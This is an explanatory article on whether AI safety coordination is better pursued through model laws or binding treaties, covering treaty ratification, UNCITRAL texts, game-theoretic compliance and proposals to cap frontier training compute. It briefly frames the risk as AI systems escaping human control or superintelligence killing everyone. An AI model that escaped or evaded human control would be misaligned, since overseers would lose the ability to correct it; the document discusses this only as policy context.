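# Model laws or binding treaties for international AI safety coordination

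## What model laws and treaties are, and how each takes effect

International coordination on AI safety is governments' effort to agree on common rules for preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through accidents, misuse or systems that escape human control. Much of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in a few countries build these models, but people use them nearly everywhere, so a rule that only one country adopts leaves large gaps. Governments that want to close these gaps must choose a legal form for their agreement, and the two main candidates are the model law and the treaty.

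A model law is a text that negotiators from many countries draft for national legislatures to enact, with changes if they wish. It binds nobody until a legislature enacts it, and then it applies only as that country's domestic law. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) describes a model law as a "suggested pattern" for lawmakers to consider. Model laws therefore count as soft law, meaning international texts that guide conduct without being legally binding, such as declarations, codes and technical standards. A treaty, also called a convention, is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. UNCITRAL has drafted both model laws and treaties for decades, on subjects such as arbitration, insolvency and electronic commerce.

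### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty starts with a mandate, in which governments, usually through an international organisation, decide that a subject needs a binding text and choose a forum to negotiate it. At UNCITRAL, the forum is normally a working group that is open to all the Commission's member states, meets once or twice a year and decides by consensus. UNCITRAL (2007) describes consensus as an effort to address every concern that participants raise, and says it does not give any one state a veto over the prevailing view.

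When the text is ready, the negotiating states adopt it, which settles only the wording. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make treaties, sets the rules for adoption. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

States then sign the treaty, which usually commits them to very little. A signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but this duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join.

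Ratification is the formal act by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), the interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty requires. There is generally no deadline for ratifying. Even if the national parliament has voted in favour, the government must still deposit a signed instrument with the treaty's official custodian, often the UN Secretary-General.

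A state that dislikes one provision of a treaty can sometimes join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the provision's legal effect for that state. But the treaty may forbid reservations, and international law rules out any that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. UNCITRAL's own conventions allow few or none.

A ratified treaty does not bind its parties until it enters into force. Drafters usually set a minimum number of ratifications for this. If they set no condition, every negotiating state must consent. States adopted the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. Estrella Faria (2009) wrote in *Future Directions of Legal Harmonisation and Law Reform* as head of UNIDROIT, another intergovernmental body that drafts commercial law. He attributed much of the delay in bringing treaties into force to ratification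 procedures that, in some countries, involve several authorities and take years.

The last step, domestic implementation, matters most for AI because a treaty in force binds states, while the conduct at issue is that of companies. Some constitutions let courts apply certain treaty provisions directly, but a duty on private developers will normally need a statute or regulation, which the state must adopt. A parliament's refusal to legislate does not excuse the state under international law, since a party may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

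States also enforce treaties against one another. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes the usual process, in which only a state injured by the breach may complain. It can do so through diplomacy, or through a formal dispute procedure if the states concerned have accepted one. The state in breach owes reparation, preferably by restoring the earlier situation and otherwise by paying money or apologising. Such remedies are often hard to obtain, so international law also permits proportionate self-help, such as suspending foreign aid. None of these measures allows a foreign government to fine the company whose conduct caused the breach.

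### How a model law comes to bind

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts a model law much as it drafts a convention, with a working group, successive drafts and a search for consensus. It can then adopt the model law, which states do not sign or ratify, at its own annual session. A convention needs a diplomatic conference or a session of the UN General Assembly acting in that role. UNCITRAL (2013) gives this difference in adoption as a reason why model laws may cost less to prepare.

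A recent example is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers contracts that automated systems form or perform. The UN General Assembly records that the working group gave the project three sessions in 2022 and 2023. In July 2024 the UN Information Service (2024) announced that the Commission had adopted the text, which extends to contracting with AI techniques. The General Assembly passed its resolution on the model law that December. The drafting took about two years, which is quick by treaty standards, but the finished text did not itself create any new legal duties for companies or governments.

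The model law is drafted as a statute for countries to enact. Its scope article opens with "This Law applies to", as a domestic act might. The official edition includes a guide to enactment, a commentary for the officials who will turn the model into a national bill. Such guides record the policy choices behind the text and identify provisions a country might need to vary.

Some variation between national versions of a model law is intended. *Less is More in International Private Law* (Block-Lieb and Halliday, 2015) examines UNCITRAL's model law on cross-border insolvency, in which square brackets mark places where each legislature must insert references to its own law. Legislatures can also change the rest of the text. UNCITRAL asks them to change as little as possible but cannot require it. How much they change seems to depend on the kind of text. States have made relatively few changes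 to the 1985 model law on arbitration, whose articles depend on one another. They have changed the more conceptual 1996 model law on electronic commerce more freely, keeping most of its principles but varying the wording and the combination of provisions.

Once a legislature passes a bill based on a model law, it becomes ordinary law. It binds companies directly, and regulators and national courts enforce it. Courts in different countries may still interpret identical wording differently. UNCITRAL publishes summaries of decisions on its texts to encourage consistent interpretation, though judges need not follow foreign rulings.

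The same legislature can later amend or repeal the act. Block-Lieb and Halliday point out that only domestic law governs this, whereas international law governs leaving a convention.

### Hard and soft law as matters of degree

It is tempting to file treaties under "hard law" and model laws under "soft law" and stop there. Abbott and colleagues offer a better scale, with three dimensions that can vary independently. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the extent to which states have given third parties, such as courts or international agencies, authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it or make further rules. Their ratings of five international arrangements show how far the combinations range:

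| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

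A treaty can bind its parties yet require almost nothing of them. The side agreement on labour to the North American Free Trade Agreement obliged its parties to "provide for high labor standards", a duty so general that a breach would be hard to prove. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it judges that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Vague terms can also be a first step towards precise ones. The 1985 ozone convention contained mostly general language, and the precise rules came two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The 1985 treaty was a framework convention, which sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols or annexes.

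A model law moves along the scale from soft to hard law when a country enacts it. Before enactment, it resembles the Helsinki Final Act, which is precisely worded but not legally binding. After enactment in a country with working courts, it is a statute, and Abbott and colleagues treat statutes in highly developed legal systems as the prototype of hard law. A soft international text can therefore end up constraining a company more tightly than a binding treaty does, but only in the countries that enact it. Even if fifty legislatures enact the same model law, their states owe each other no legal obligation under it.

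All three dimensions describe rules and procedures. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left effects out of the definition so that people could ask whether more binding rules lead to more compliance. A high score on obligation is therefore not evidence that states will comply.

### One rule in two forms

Reporting deadlines for AI incidents already differ within a single country. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, while California's equivalent law allows 15 days, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Suppose that governments want a single 72-hour rule for serious incidents, such as the theft of a frontier model or a malfunction that kills people. As a model provision, it might read:

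> A developer of a frontier model shall report any serious incident to [the authority that the enacting State designates] within 72 hours of learning of it.

As a treaty article, it might read:

> Each Party shall ensure that developers of frontier models within its jurisdiction report any serious incident to its competent authority within 72 hours of learning of it.

Both texts set the same deadline, but the model provision places the duty on the developer, while the treaty article places it on the state. The following example uses three imaginary states: Aster, which acts at once; Birch, which wants different terms; and Cedar, which does nothing.

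Aster's parliament writes the name of its regulator into the brackets of the model provision and passes the text otherwise unchanged. A developer in Aster that waits a week to report an incident has broken the law, and the regulator can pursue it in Aster's courts for whatever penalties the act provides. Birch's parliament adopts the provision but replaces 72 hours with 15 days. This breaches no obligation to other countries, though a company that operates in both Aster and Birch now has two deadlines to track. Cedar does not adopt the provision, and no other government has any legal ground for complaint. If Aster's next parliament repeals the rule, Birch has no legal ground for complaint either.

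The example for the treaty article assumes that the treaty needs two ratifications to enter into force. Aster signs, passes an implementing statute and ratifies within the year. Its developers face the same 72-hour duty as before, because the statute binds them whether or not the treaty is in force. Aster itself owes nothing to other states until a second state ratifies.

The treaty cannot enter into force without Birch. If the treaty forbids reservations, Birch must accept 72 hours or stay out. If the treaty allows them, Birch can ratify with a reservation that substitutes 15 days. Unless Aster objects, the Vienna Convention makes that change reciprocal, so Aster also owes Birch only the 15-day standard.

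Suppose instead that Birch ratifies without a reservation and then never passes a statute. Its developers may have no duty to report anything, but Birch is in breach of the treaty and cannot use its parliament's refusal as a defence. Aster may complain, but it would have to show that the breach injured it, which is not obvious when the missing report would have gone to Birch's own regulator. A treaty meant to protect other countries would need a second article requiring governments to pass the reports on to them. The treaty also changes the effect of repeal, because Aster would be answerable to Birch if it repealed its statute while still a party.

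The choice between a treaty and a model law makes no difference to Cedar, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If the most advanced developer works in Cedar, neither draft applies to it, except where Aster's statute also covers foreign companies that sell their models in Aster. Unlike the model law, the treaty constrains states that have joined but are reconsidering.

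The value of that hold depends partly on how many states would adopt each form, how soon, and whether they would include the countries where frontier developers work. It also depends on compliance, since a binding promise is worth more than a non-binding one only if making it changes how states in Birch's position behave.

The definition of a serious incident may need rewriting within a year or two, but by default an amendment to a treaty binds only the parties that accept it. Some treaties avoid this through tacit acceptance, under which a technical amendment binds every party that does not object by a deadline. Estrella Faria doubted in 2009 that states would agree to amendments taking effect without their express approval, at least in commercial law.

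The choice between a model law and a treaty also depends on the task. Incident reporting can begin in one country alone. Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts tests or certificates from another without repeating them, needs at least two governments that trust each other's work. Compensation for cross-border harm may need a court in one country to enforce a judgment from another against an unwilling company.

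## The case for a binding treaty

Most of the people who argue hardest for a binding AI treaty want governments to limit how powerful AI systems become, or at least to stop companies from training systems that nobody can show to be safe. This is a bigger task than reporting incidents, recognising foreign tests or compensating victims. The case for a treaty rests largely on the problem that a state keeping such a limit gives something up and cannot easily tell whether its rivals are keeping the limit too.

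### What the advocates propose

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals researchers and campaigners had made since 2023, then set out their own. They give three reasons for preferring international rules to purely national ones. The supply chain for AI chips spans many countries, so checking compliance takes cooperation. Harm from AI crosses borders. And states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

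Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which development could continue unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. Oversight would begin above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. Computation is only a rough proxy for danger, but officials can measure it, and larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. The thresholds proposed in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a ten-thousandfold difference. Scholefield and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

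Above the threshold, the institutes would test each model at intervals during its development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much computation their customers use. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, development would pause. The paper's abstract authorizes the institutes to order a pause, but the detailed provisions leave it to the member states to make it happen. This is a weakness because the state with the leading developer has the most to lose from a pause.

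The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, goes much further in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. MIRI admits that it has little expertise in international law and offers the text as an illustration.

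The draft would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that 50 to 100 models had passed by mid-2025. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new international agency, which could refuse or pause them. Smaller runs would need no approval. The draft would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Within 120 days, each party would have to bring every large cluster of AI chips into facilities that the agency monitors. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

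If the agency suspected a hidden project, a majority of its 15-member council could order an inspection, and the host state would have to open the site within 24 hours. As a last resort, parties could take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, against both members and non-members. Since the treaty could not bind outsiders, the legality of striking a non-member would depend on the general law of self-defence. The draft invokes that law, but many states would dispute its interpretation, which is broad enough to cover pre-emptive attacks on data centres.

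People with long careers in diplomacy and law have also called for binding rules. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) records that The Elders, a group of former political leaders, want a treaty that creates an international AI safety agency. Mary Robinson, a former chair of the group, wrote *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They point out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and argue that governments must now do the same for AI.

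Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, and both now teach at Yale. Legal efforts need not mean a new treaty. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* describes the Oxford Process, a group that includes Koh and issues statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations. More than 100 specialists signed each statement, and the group plans to address AI as well. Such statements need no ratification, but they cannot create an inspectorate or a limit on AI training that existing law does not contain.

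### Why a shared text does not hold

Suppose Aster and Birch, two of the imaginary states from the previous section, agree to the same limit on training. Each then decides privately whether to comply. The table gives illustrative payoffs for each state, with Aster's first.

| | Birch complies | Birch breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Aster complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Aster breaks the rule** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

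If Birch complies, Aster gets 3 by complying and 4 by breaking the rule. If Birch breaks the rule, Aster gets 0 by complying and 1 by breaking it too. Breaking the rule is therefore one point better for Aster whatever Birch does, and the same reasoning applies to Birch. So both break it and get 1, although each would get 3 if both complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Agreeing on a text doesn't change these payoffs. Even if Aster and Birch enacted the same model law in the same week, each would still do better by quietly exempting its leading developer. The law lets Aster's regulator fine a company in Aster, but it gives nobody a way to penalise Aster itself. A treaty that only repeats the limit is hardly better, because although it makes a breach unlawful, a state that nobody catches still gets its payoff of 4.

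What changes the result is a real prospect of detection and punishment. Let *p* be the probability that others detect a breach, and *F* the penalty that the breaker then suffers, in the same units as the table. Breaking the rule gains one point and costs *p* × *F* on average, so compliance pays when

*p* × *F* ≥ 1.

(At exactly 1, the state is indifferent.) With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 4, as much as the state hoped to win by cheating. The minimum falls to 2 if the chance is 50% and rises to 20 if it is 5%.

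The 1 in the formula is the size of the temptation in this table. Suppose Birch believes that a secret lead in AI would be worth 20 to it instead of 4. Birch's temptation while Aster complies is then 17, and at 25% detection the penalty would have to be 68. It is hard to imagine how anyone could impose a penalty that large on a nuclear power.

Whether a government needs a penalty to keep it from racing therefore depends largely on how much it thinks winning is worth. MIRI believes a race to superintelligence ends badly for everyone, including the winner. A government that agreed would replace the payoff of 4 with a catastrophe and would need no penalty. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But governments act on their own estimates,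 and one that expects to win safely still faces the dilemma. Even a government that fears superintelligence would want evidence that its rival fears it too.

### Where a model law is enough

Many useful rules create no such temptation. Suppose Aster and Birch need a common format for incident reports. If they use the same format, each gets 3. If they use different ones, each gets 1, because officials must convert every report by hand. Once both use the same format, a state that switches alone drops from 3 to 1.

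Game theorists call this a coordination game. There is no cheating to detect or punish, so the states need only a text good enough to copy, which a model law provides. A model law can work even if the states disagree about which format is best. If the common format suits Aster and gives Birch a payoff of only 2, Birch still loses by abandoning it.

Unlike the reporting format, the duty to report needs enforcement, because a government might well gain by letting its companies hide embarrassing incidents while it reads everyone else's reports. Since rules on the same subject can differ in this way, it would be a mistake to choose one legal form for the whole subject.

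### Reciprocity and inspection

The parties to a treaty can penalize cheating themselves, without a world court. International law lets a party suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach, so if Aster catches Birch cheating, Aster can stop observing the limit too. Birch's payoff then falls from 3 to 1, a loss of two points for each year of suspension. If cheating is detected 25% of the time, Birch would lose only half a point on average from a one-year suspension, which is too little to deter it. A two-year suspension is just enough, if Birch cares about future years as much as the present one.

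Retaliation of this kind suits states that expect to deal with each other for a long time. It works badly where a single breach could decide the contest. MIRI is worried about that kind of breach, which is why its draft relies so heavily on inspection and, ultimately, on force.

Reciprocity can also take the form of benefits for members. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that forgo nuclear weapons receive access to peaceful nuclear technology. Baker suggests a similar bargain in which states that accept limits on AI gain access to the most advanced systems. MIRI's draft would let members buy AI chips under supervision while normally refusing sales to everyone else. These benefits give states a reason to join and stay.

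Inspection is perhaps the clearest advantage of a treaty. A state cannot send officials into another state's data centres without that state's consent, and a treaty is the usual way to obtain it in advance. A model law could also invite foreign inspectors, but the host's legislature could withdraw the invitation as soon as they asked to see something it did not want to show them.

MIRI lists precedents for intrusive inspection. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect certain facilities for 13 years, and each could monitor the gates of a former missile plant around the clock. Their 1991 treaty on strategic arms led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras. In the formula, inspectors raise *p*, and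 doubling *p* halves the penalty needed for compliance, which is valuable when the parties are too powerful for anyone to punish severely.

### Whether a treaty outlasts a government

A new government can quickly revoke national rules on AI. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. If the United States had owed other countries the same duty under a treaty, the new administration would have inherited it.

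But a new government can also withdraw from a treaty. MIRI's draft includes the "supreme interests" exit clause usual in arms control and requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

States do use withdrawal clauses. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was supposed to last indefinitely, and it remained in force through five changes of American president and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and continued its programme despite UN sanctions.

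Still, leaving the treaty openly is less dangerous to the other parties than cheating. A secret violator gets 4 while its partner gets 0. If a state gives a year's notice, its partners can prepare to drop the limit when it does, and everyone gets 1. A state that expects only 1 from open competition has no reason to leave, but one that expects to win the race might, and a new government may be more confident of winning than the one that signed.

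A year is a fairly long time in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), the paper version of MIRI's proposal, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A 12-month notice period for withdrawal is longer than that lead, so it would be worth having if the departing state kept to the limit until the period ended.

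MIRI's draft goes further and would require a state to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters before leaving. This seems optimistic, since a government that leaves in order to build powerful AI will want to keep its chips. MIRI concedes that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and it mentions some physical alternatives. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These devices would constrain a future government more than any treaty clause, but they would also make it much harder to get states to sign.

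### A treaty without the United States and China

Critics and advocates of a treaty agree that a ban on dangerous training does little if the countries where most of that training happens stay outside it. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would have to include both the United States and China to be effective. Baker notes that both countries have traditionally been reluctant to accept international legal limits affecting sovereignty or national security, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

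One reply is to start with the United States and China and add other countries later. Scher and colleagues make these two the first members of the governing council and expect them to draw in nearly every other country through influence, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. They think wider membership matters because an agreement between the two alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. The draft that accompanies the book instead gives council seats to all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states.

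Baker offers chemical weapons control as a precedent. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an accord on these weapons and pledged to work for a global ban, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. The parallel is imperfect because chemical weapons were of limited military value to states with nuclear arsenals, while both Washington and Beijing regard advanced AI as a source of wealth and power.

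Another reply is that political will can change quickly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become feasible only in a crisis. Negotiators took more than ten years to get from the first UN discussions of nuclear supervision to the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Baker concludes that lawyers should start preparing for AI now. Preparing early is sensible, but relying on a crisis to create political will is hard to accept for anyone who thinks the world might not recover from the first one. Scholefield and colleagues' partial answer is to make companies report smaller incidents now, so that governments see evidence of harm before a catastrophe. National laws could require these reports without a treaty.

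### Whether anyone could verify it

No penalty will deter a breach that nobody can detect. Advocates of a treaty accept this too, and they devote most of their technical work to trying to show that detection is possible. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways that are open to verification, reporting and independent audit.

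The argument starts with hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. According to MIRI, one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The largest existing data centres are hard to hide because they are so big and use so much power.

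MIRI thinks detection gets harder as clusters shrink. Sites equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips are easy to find, and intelligence agencies can probably locate those with 10,000. MIRI is unsure about 1,000 and expects that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. But small clusters are also slow, and it estimates that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP. Detection is therefore most likely for the projects that could do the most damage soonest, at least while training takes so much computation.

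Other breaches are harder to catch. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that verification is difficult, especially when inspectors must tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a banned idea without leaving much trace. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. MIRI proposes doing this partly by limiting the speed of the connections between chips, but that relies on the training methods of 2025. It also judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much just by running. That judgement is now outdated, as AI systems do a growing share of the leading companies' research.

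Inspectors under the conditional treaty must also judge whether a model is safe, as well as whether a state has obeyed the rules. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A developer could therefore pass every audit and still build something dangerous. MIRI's fixed limit avoids this judgement but would ban many harmless models.

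Delay weakens the case for both proposals. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, and inspectors will have to search for smaller clusters. A treaty that was verifiable in 2025 may not be verifiable by the time enough governments want one.

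## The case for model laws and other non-binding texts

Supporters of non-binding texts also worry about delay, but they want governments to begin with rules that need no ratification. Few of them oppose treaties outright. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, concede that a treaty "would be preferable" but argue that international AI governance cannot wait for one. Their paper grew out of workshops that the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a New York nonprofit, helped run in 2023.

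The Carnegie Council's plan for AI governance has five components, and Wallach and colleagues think that only one of them, a governance body with limited enforcement powers, needs a treaty. That body would promote compliance with global standards. A neutral technical organisation would track which laws and standards are gaining acceptance around the world. The plan also includes a toolbox for certifying that organisations meet the global standards, and software for audits and risk reduction. A Global AI Observatory would give governments independent research and take on jobs that existing institutions neglect.

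That division fits the payoffs in the previous section, since enforcement matters most where states are tempted to cheat. Wallach and colleagues also expect soft law to prepare the ground for treaties by letting states try out commitments before formalising them. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had no binding force when the UN adopted it in 1948. The binding covenants based on it followed 18 years later, in 1966, and a similar delay may be too slow for AI.

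Wallach and colleagues define soft law broadly enough to include insurers' requirements and the ethical conditions that journals set for publishing research. Much of the academic case for soft law concerns codes, standards and institutions of this kind. A model law is similarly flexible, but a legislature can also enact it as binding law.

### No ratification

Johnson and Bowman (2021) argue in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that treaties are poorly suited to fast-moving technologies because they take years to negotiate and bind only the states that join. Their main example is the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, which Canada, the United States and Australia have not ratified. Scholars called for a framework convention on nanotechnology, but very little binding international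 law of any kind followed.

A state can adopt a model law without ratifying a treaty, but its parliament still has to pass a statute. A treaty on company conduct normally requires both steps, so a model law removes only one, though that can still matter. UNCITRAL (2025) reports that its 2005 convention on electronic communications was in force in 18 states by mid-2024, while more than 30 had enacted its main rules. At least a dozen states had therefore enacted the rules without the convention being in force for them.

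### Room for local law

Countries differ in who regulates technology, what penalties their courts can impose and how much power their constitutions give to regions. A treaty can leave such details open, but if it forbids reservations, one unacceptable clause can keep a country out. A legislature adopting a model law can drop the clause.

Canada shows that a model law can be adapted in two stages and still spread across a country. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that every Canadian jurisdiction has a version of UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. In 1999 a Canadian body adapted the UN text into a uniform act, and every jurisdiction except Quebec based its version on that act.

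### Direct force on companies

Johnson and Bowman consider the exclusion of private companies one of the biggest weaknesses of treaties. A model law can cover companies once a country enacts it. Enactment also makes the law enforceable within that country, which addresses the usual complaint about soft law. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, supports soft law but calls enforcement its primary limitation, because companies may ignore voluntary guidelines when commercial pressure is strong.

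A statute binds companies equally whether it implements a treaty or adopts a model law, but governments usually have to write the treaty's implementing statute themselves. A model law gives them a draft, which helps a small country with no specialists in AI law but is of little use to the United States or the European Union.

### Learning from early adopters

Pasqua describes soft law as a "living laboratory" in which governments can test ideas such as risk assessments before making them compulsory. He traces several safeguards in the European Union's AI Act to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. Model laws allow similar testing, because the first countries to enact one find its mistakes and later adopters can correct them.

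Laws on new technology often contain such mistakes. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and required royalties on equipment for making digital copies. But the act's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a court found that the act did not cover the device. If the act had been a model law, other countries could have closed the gap in their own versions, whereas a treaty with the same definition would have left the same gap in every party's obligations.

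AI rules rely on similar guesses, including the compute thresholds in the treaty proposals. Countries can learn more from one another when the faults in a bad rule become clear quickly. If an incident-reporting law produces thousands of useless reports, its failure will be obvious within months, but a law meant to prevent a rare catastrophe may look adequate until one happens.

### Progress without the largest powers

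A model law needs no minimum number of countries, so a few willing ones can start. It doesn't always need a national government either. UNCITRAL (2026) lists some model laws as in force only in parts of a country, such as certain Canadian provinces. In the United States, ratifying a formal treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate, but California and New York have already passed laws on frontier models and could align them with an international text by ordinary legislation. This may be the most practical argument for a model law on AI safety, because it could reach American developers without a federal commitment. This approach is still vulnerable to federal politics, as Pasqua notes that a presidential order of December 2025 sought to limit the states' authority over AI.

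Small and medium-sized countries can also regulate foreign companies that want to sell to them. If enough of them do so, a developer may find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. Johnson and Bowman suggested in 2021 that strict EU rules could set off a "race to the top" in this way. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the EU's data protection law changed practice worldwide, but the AI Act has not yet had the hoped-for influence abroad. Market access also gives a country no leverage over models that developers use only internally, and these could be the most dangerous.

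### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, completed in 2024, covers some uses of AI. It has ten articles, and its central rule is that a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed what an automated system did. It also allows the parties to write their terms in computer code.

Suppose a factory's AI purchasing agent orders 40,000 valves when the factory needs 400. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes the order to the factory, as the user of the system, even though nobody expected it. Under an optional article, however, the supplier may not rely on the order if the factory could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the factory did not expect it. In a country that leaves out this article, general contract law determines who bears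 the loss.

The model law does not change safety regulation. It expressly does not affect any rule on how people design, operate or use automated systems, or any duty to disclose information about them. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the text is not meant to address legal issues of AI outside contracts, although its concepts may help governments that do so. Its provision closest to safety prevents a party from escaping the consequences of breaking the law merely because it used an automated system.

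The UN General Assembly passed its resolution on the model law without a vote, but UNCITRAL has no record of any country enacting the law. UNCITRAL (2025) recorded no enactments in 2024, and UNCITRAL's September 2026 overview of model laws does not list the text. UNCITRAL depends on governments to report new laws, so it may have missed an enactment.

Two years is not long for a legislature, and the Commonwealth has written its own Model Law on Digital Trade partly to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one. It is a little discouraging, though, that one model law needs another to promote it. Drafting took two years, but the whole process took six, from first mandate to adoption. UNCITRAL began exploratory work in 2018, after Czechia proposed that it monitor legal developments in AI. The process took this long even though the subject was uncontroversial and no government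 had to restrain its own companies.

### Whether governments need an international text at all

International coordination has costs of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that governments commissioned, lists lost sovereignty, long negotiations and less experimentation with different rules. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, therefore ask which AI issues justify the effort. They assess each issue by four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

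- **Cross-border externalities** are effects on people outside the country where a company builds or runs its AI.
- **Regulatory arbitrage** occurs when companies move to places with looser rules.
- **Uneven governance capacity** means that some governments lack the staff or expertise to regulate AI well.
- **Interoperability** is the ability of different countries' rules and technical systems to work together.

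Dennis and colleagues use these factors to decide whether to cooperate internationally. The factors also matter when choosing a legal form, as the three imaginary states show.

| Factor | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border externalities | A model built in Aster helps criminals attack hospitals in Cedar | A duty that Aster owes to Cedar, which a model law cannot create |
| Regulatory arbitrage | A developer leaves Birch for Cedar when Birch tightens its rules | The same minimum rules in both countries, and a reason for Cedar to keep them |
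| Uneven governance capacity | Cedar has nobody who can test a frontier model | A ready-made statute, training and access to other countries' test results |
| Interoperability | Aster and Birch demand different safety reports on the same model | A common format, from a model law or a technical standard |

Arbitrage is the hardest of the four for a model law to address, because Cedar gains investment by keeping its rules lax, and publishing a better statute does not remove that incentive. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that poorly coordinated rules risk a regulatory race to the bottom.

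Dennis and colleagues apply the factors to nine policy areas. They find strong benefits from international action on overseeing companies that supply computing power, tracing the origin of AI-generated content, evaluating models, monitoring incidents and managing risk. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, bias and the distribution of chips. The finding on chips fits poorly with MIRI's draft treaty, which relies on tracking them. The two probably differ because MIRI wants to halt AI development, while Dennis and colleagues are ranking ordinary policy areas.

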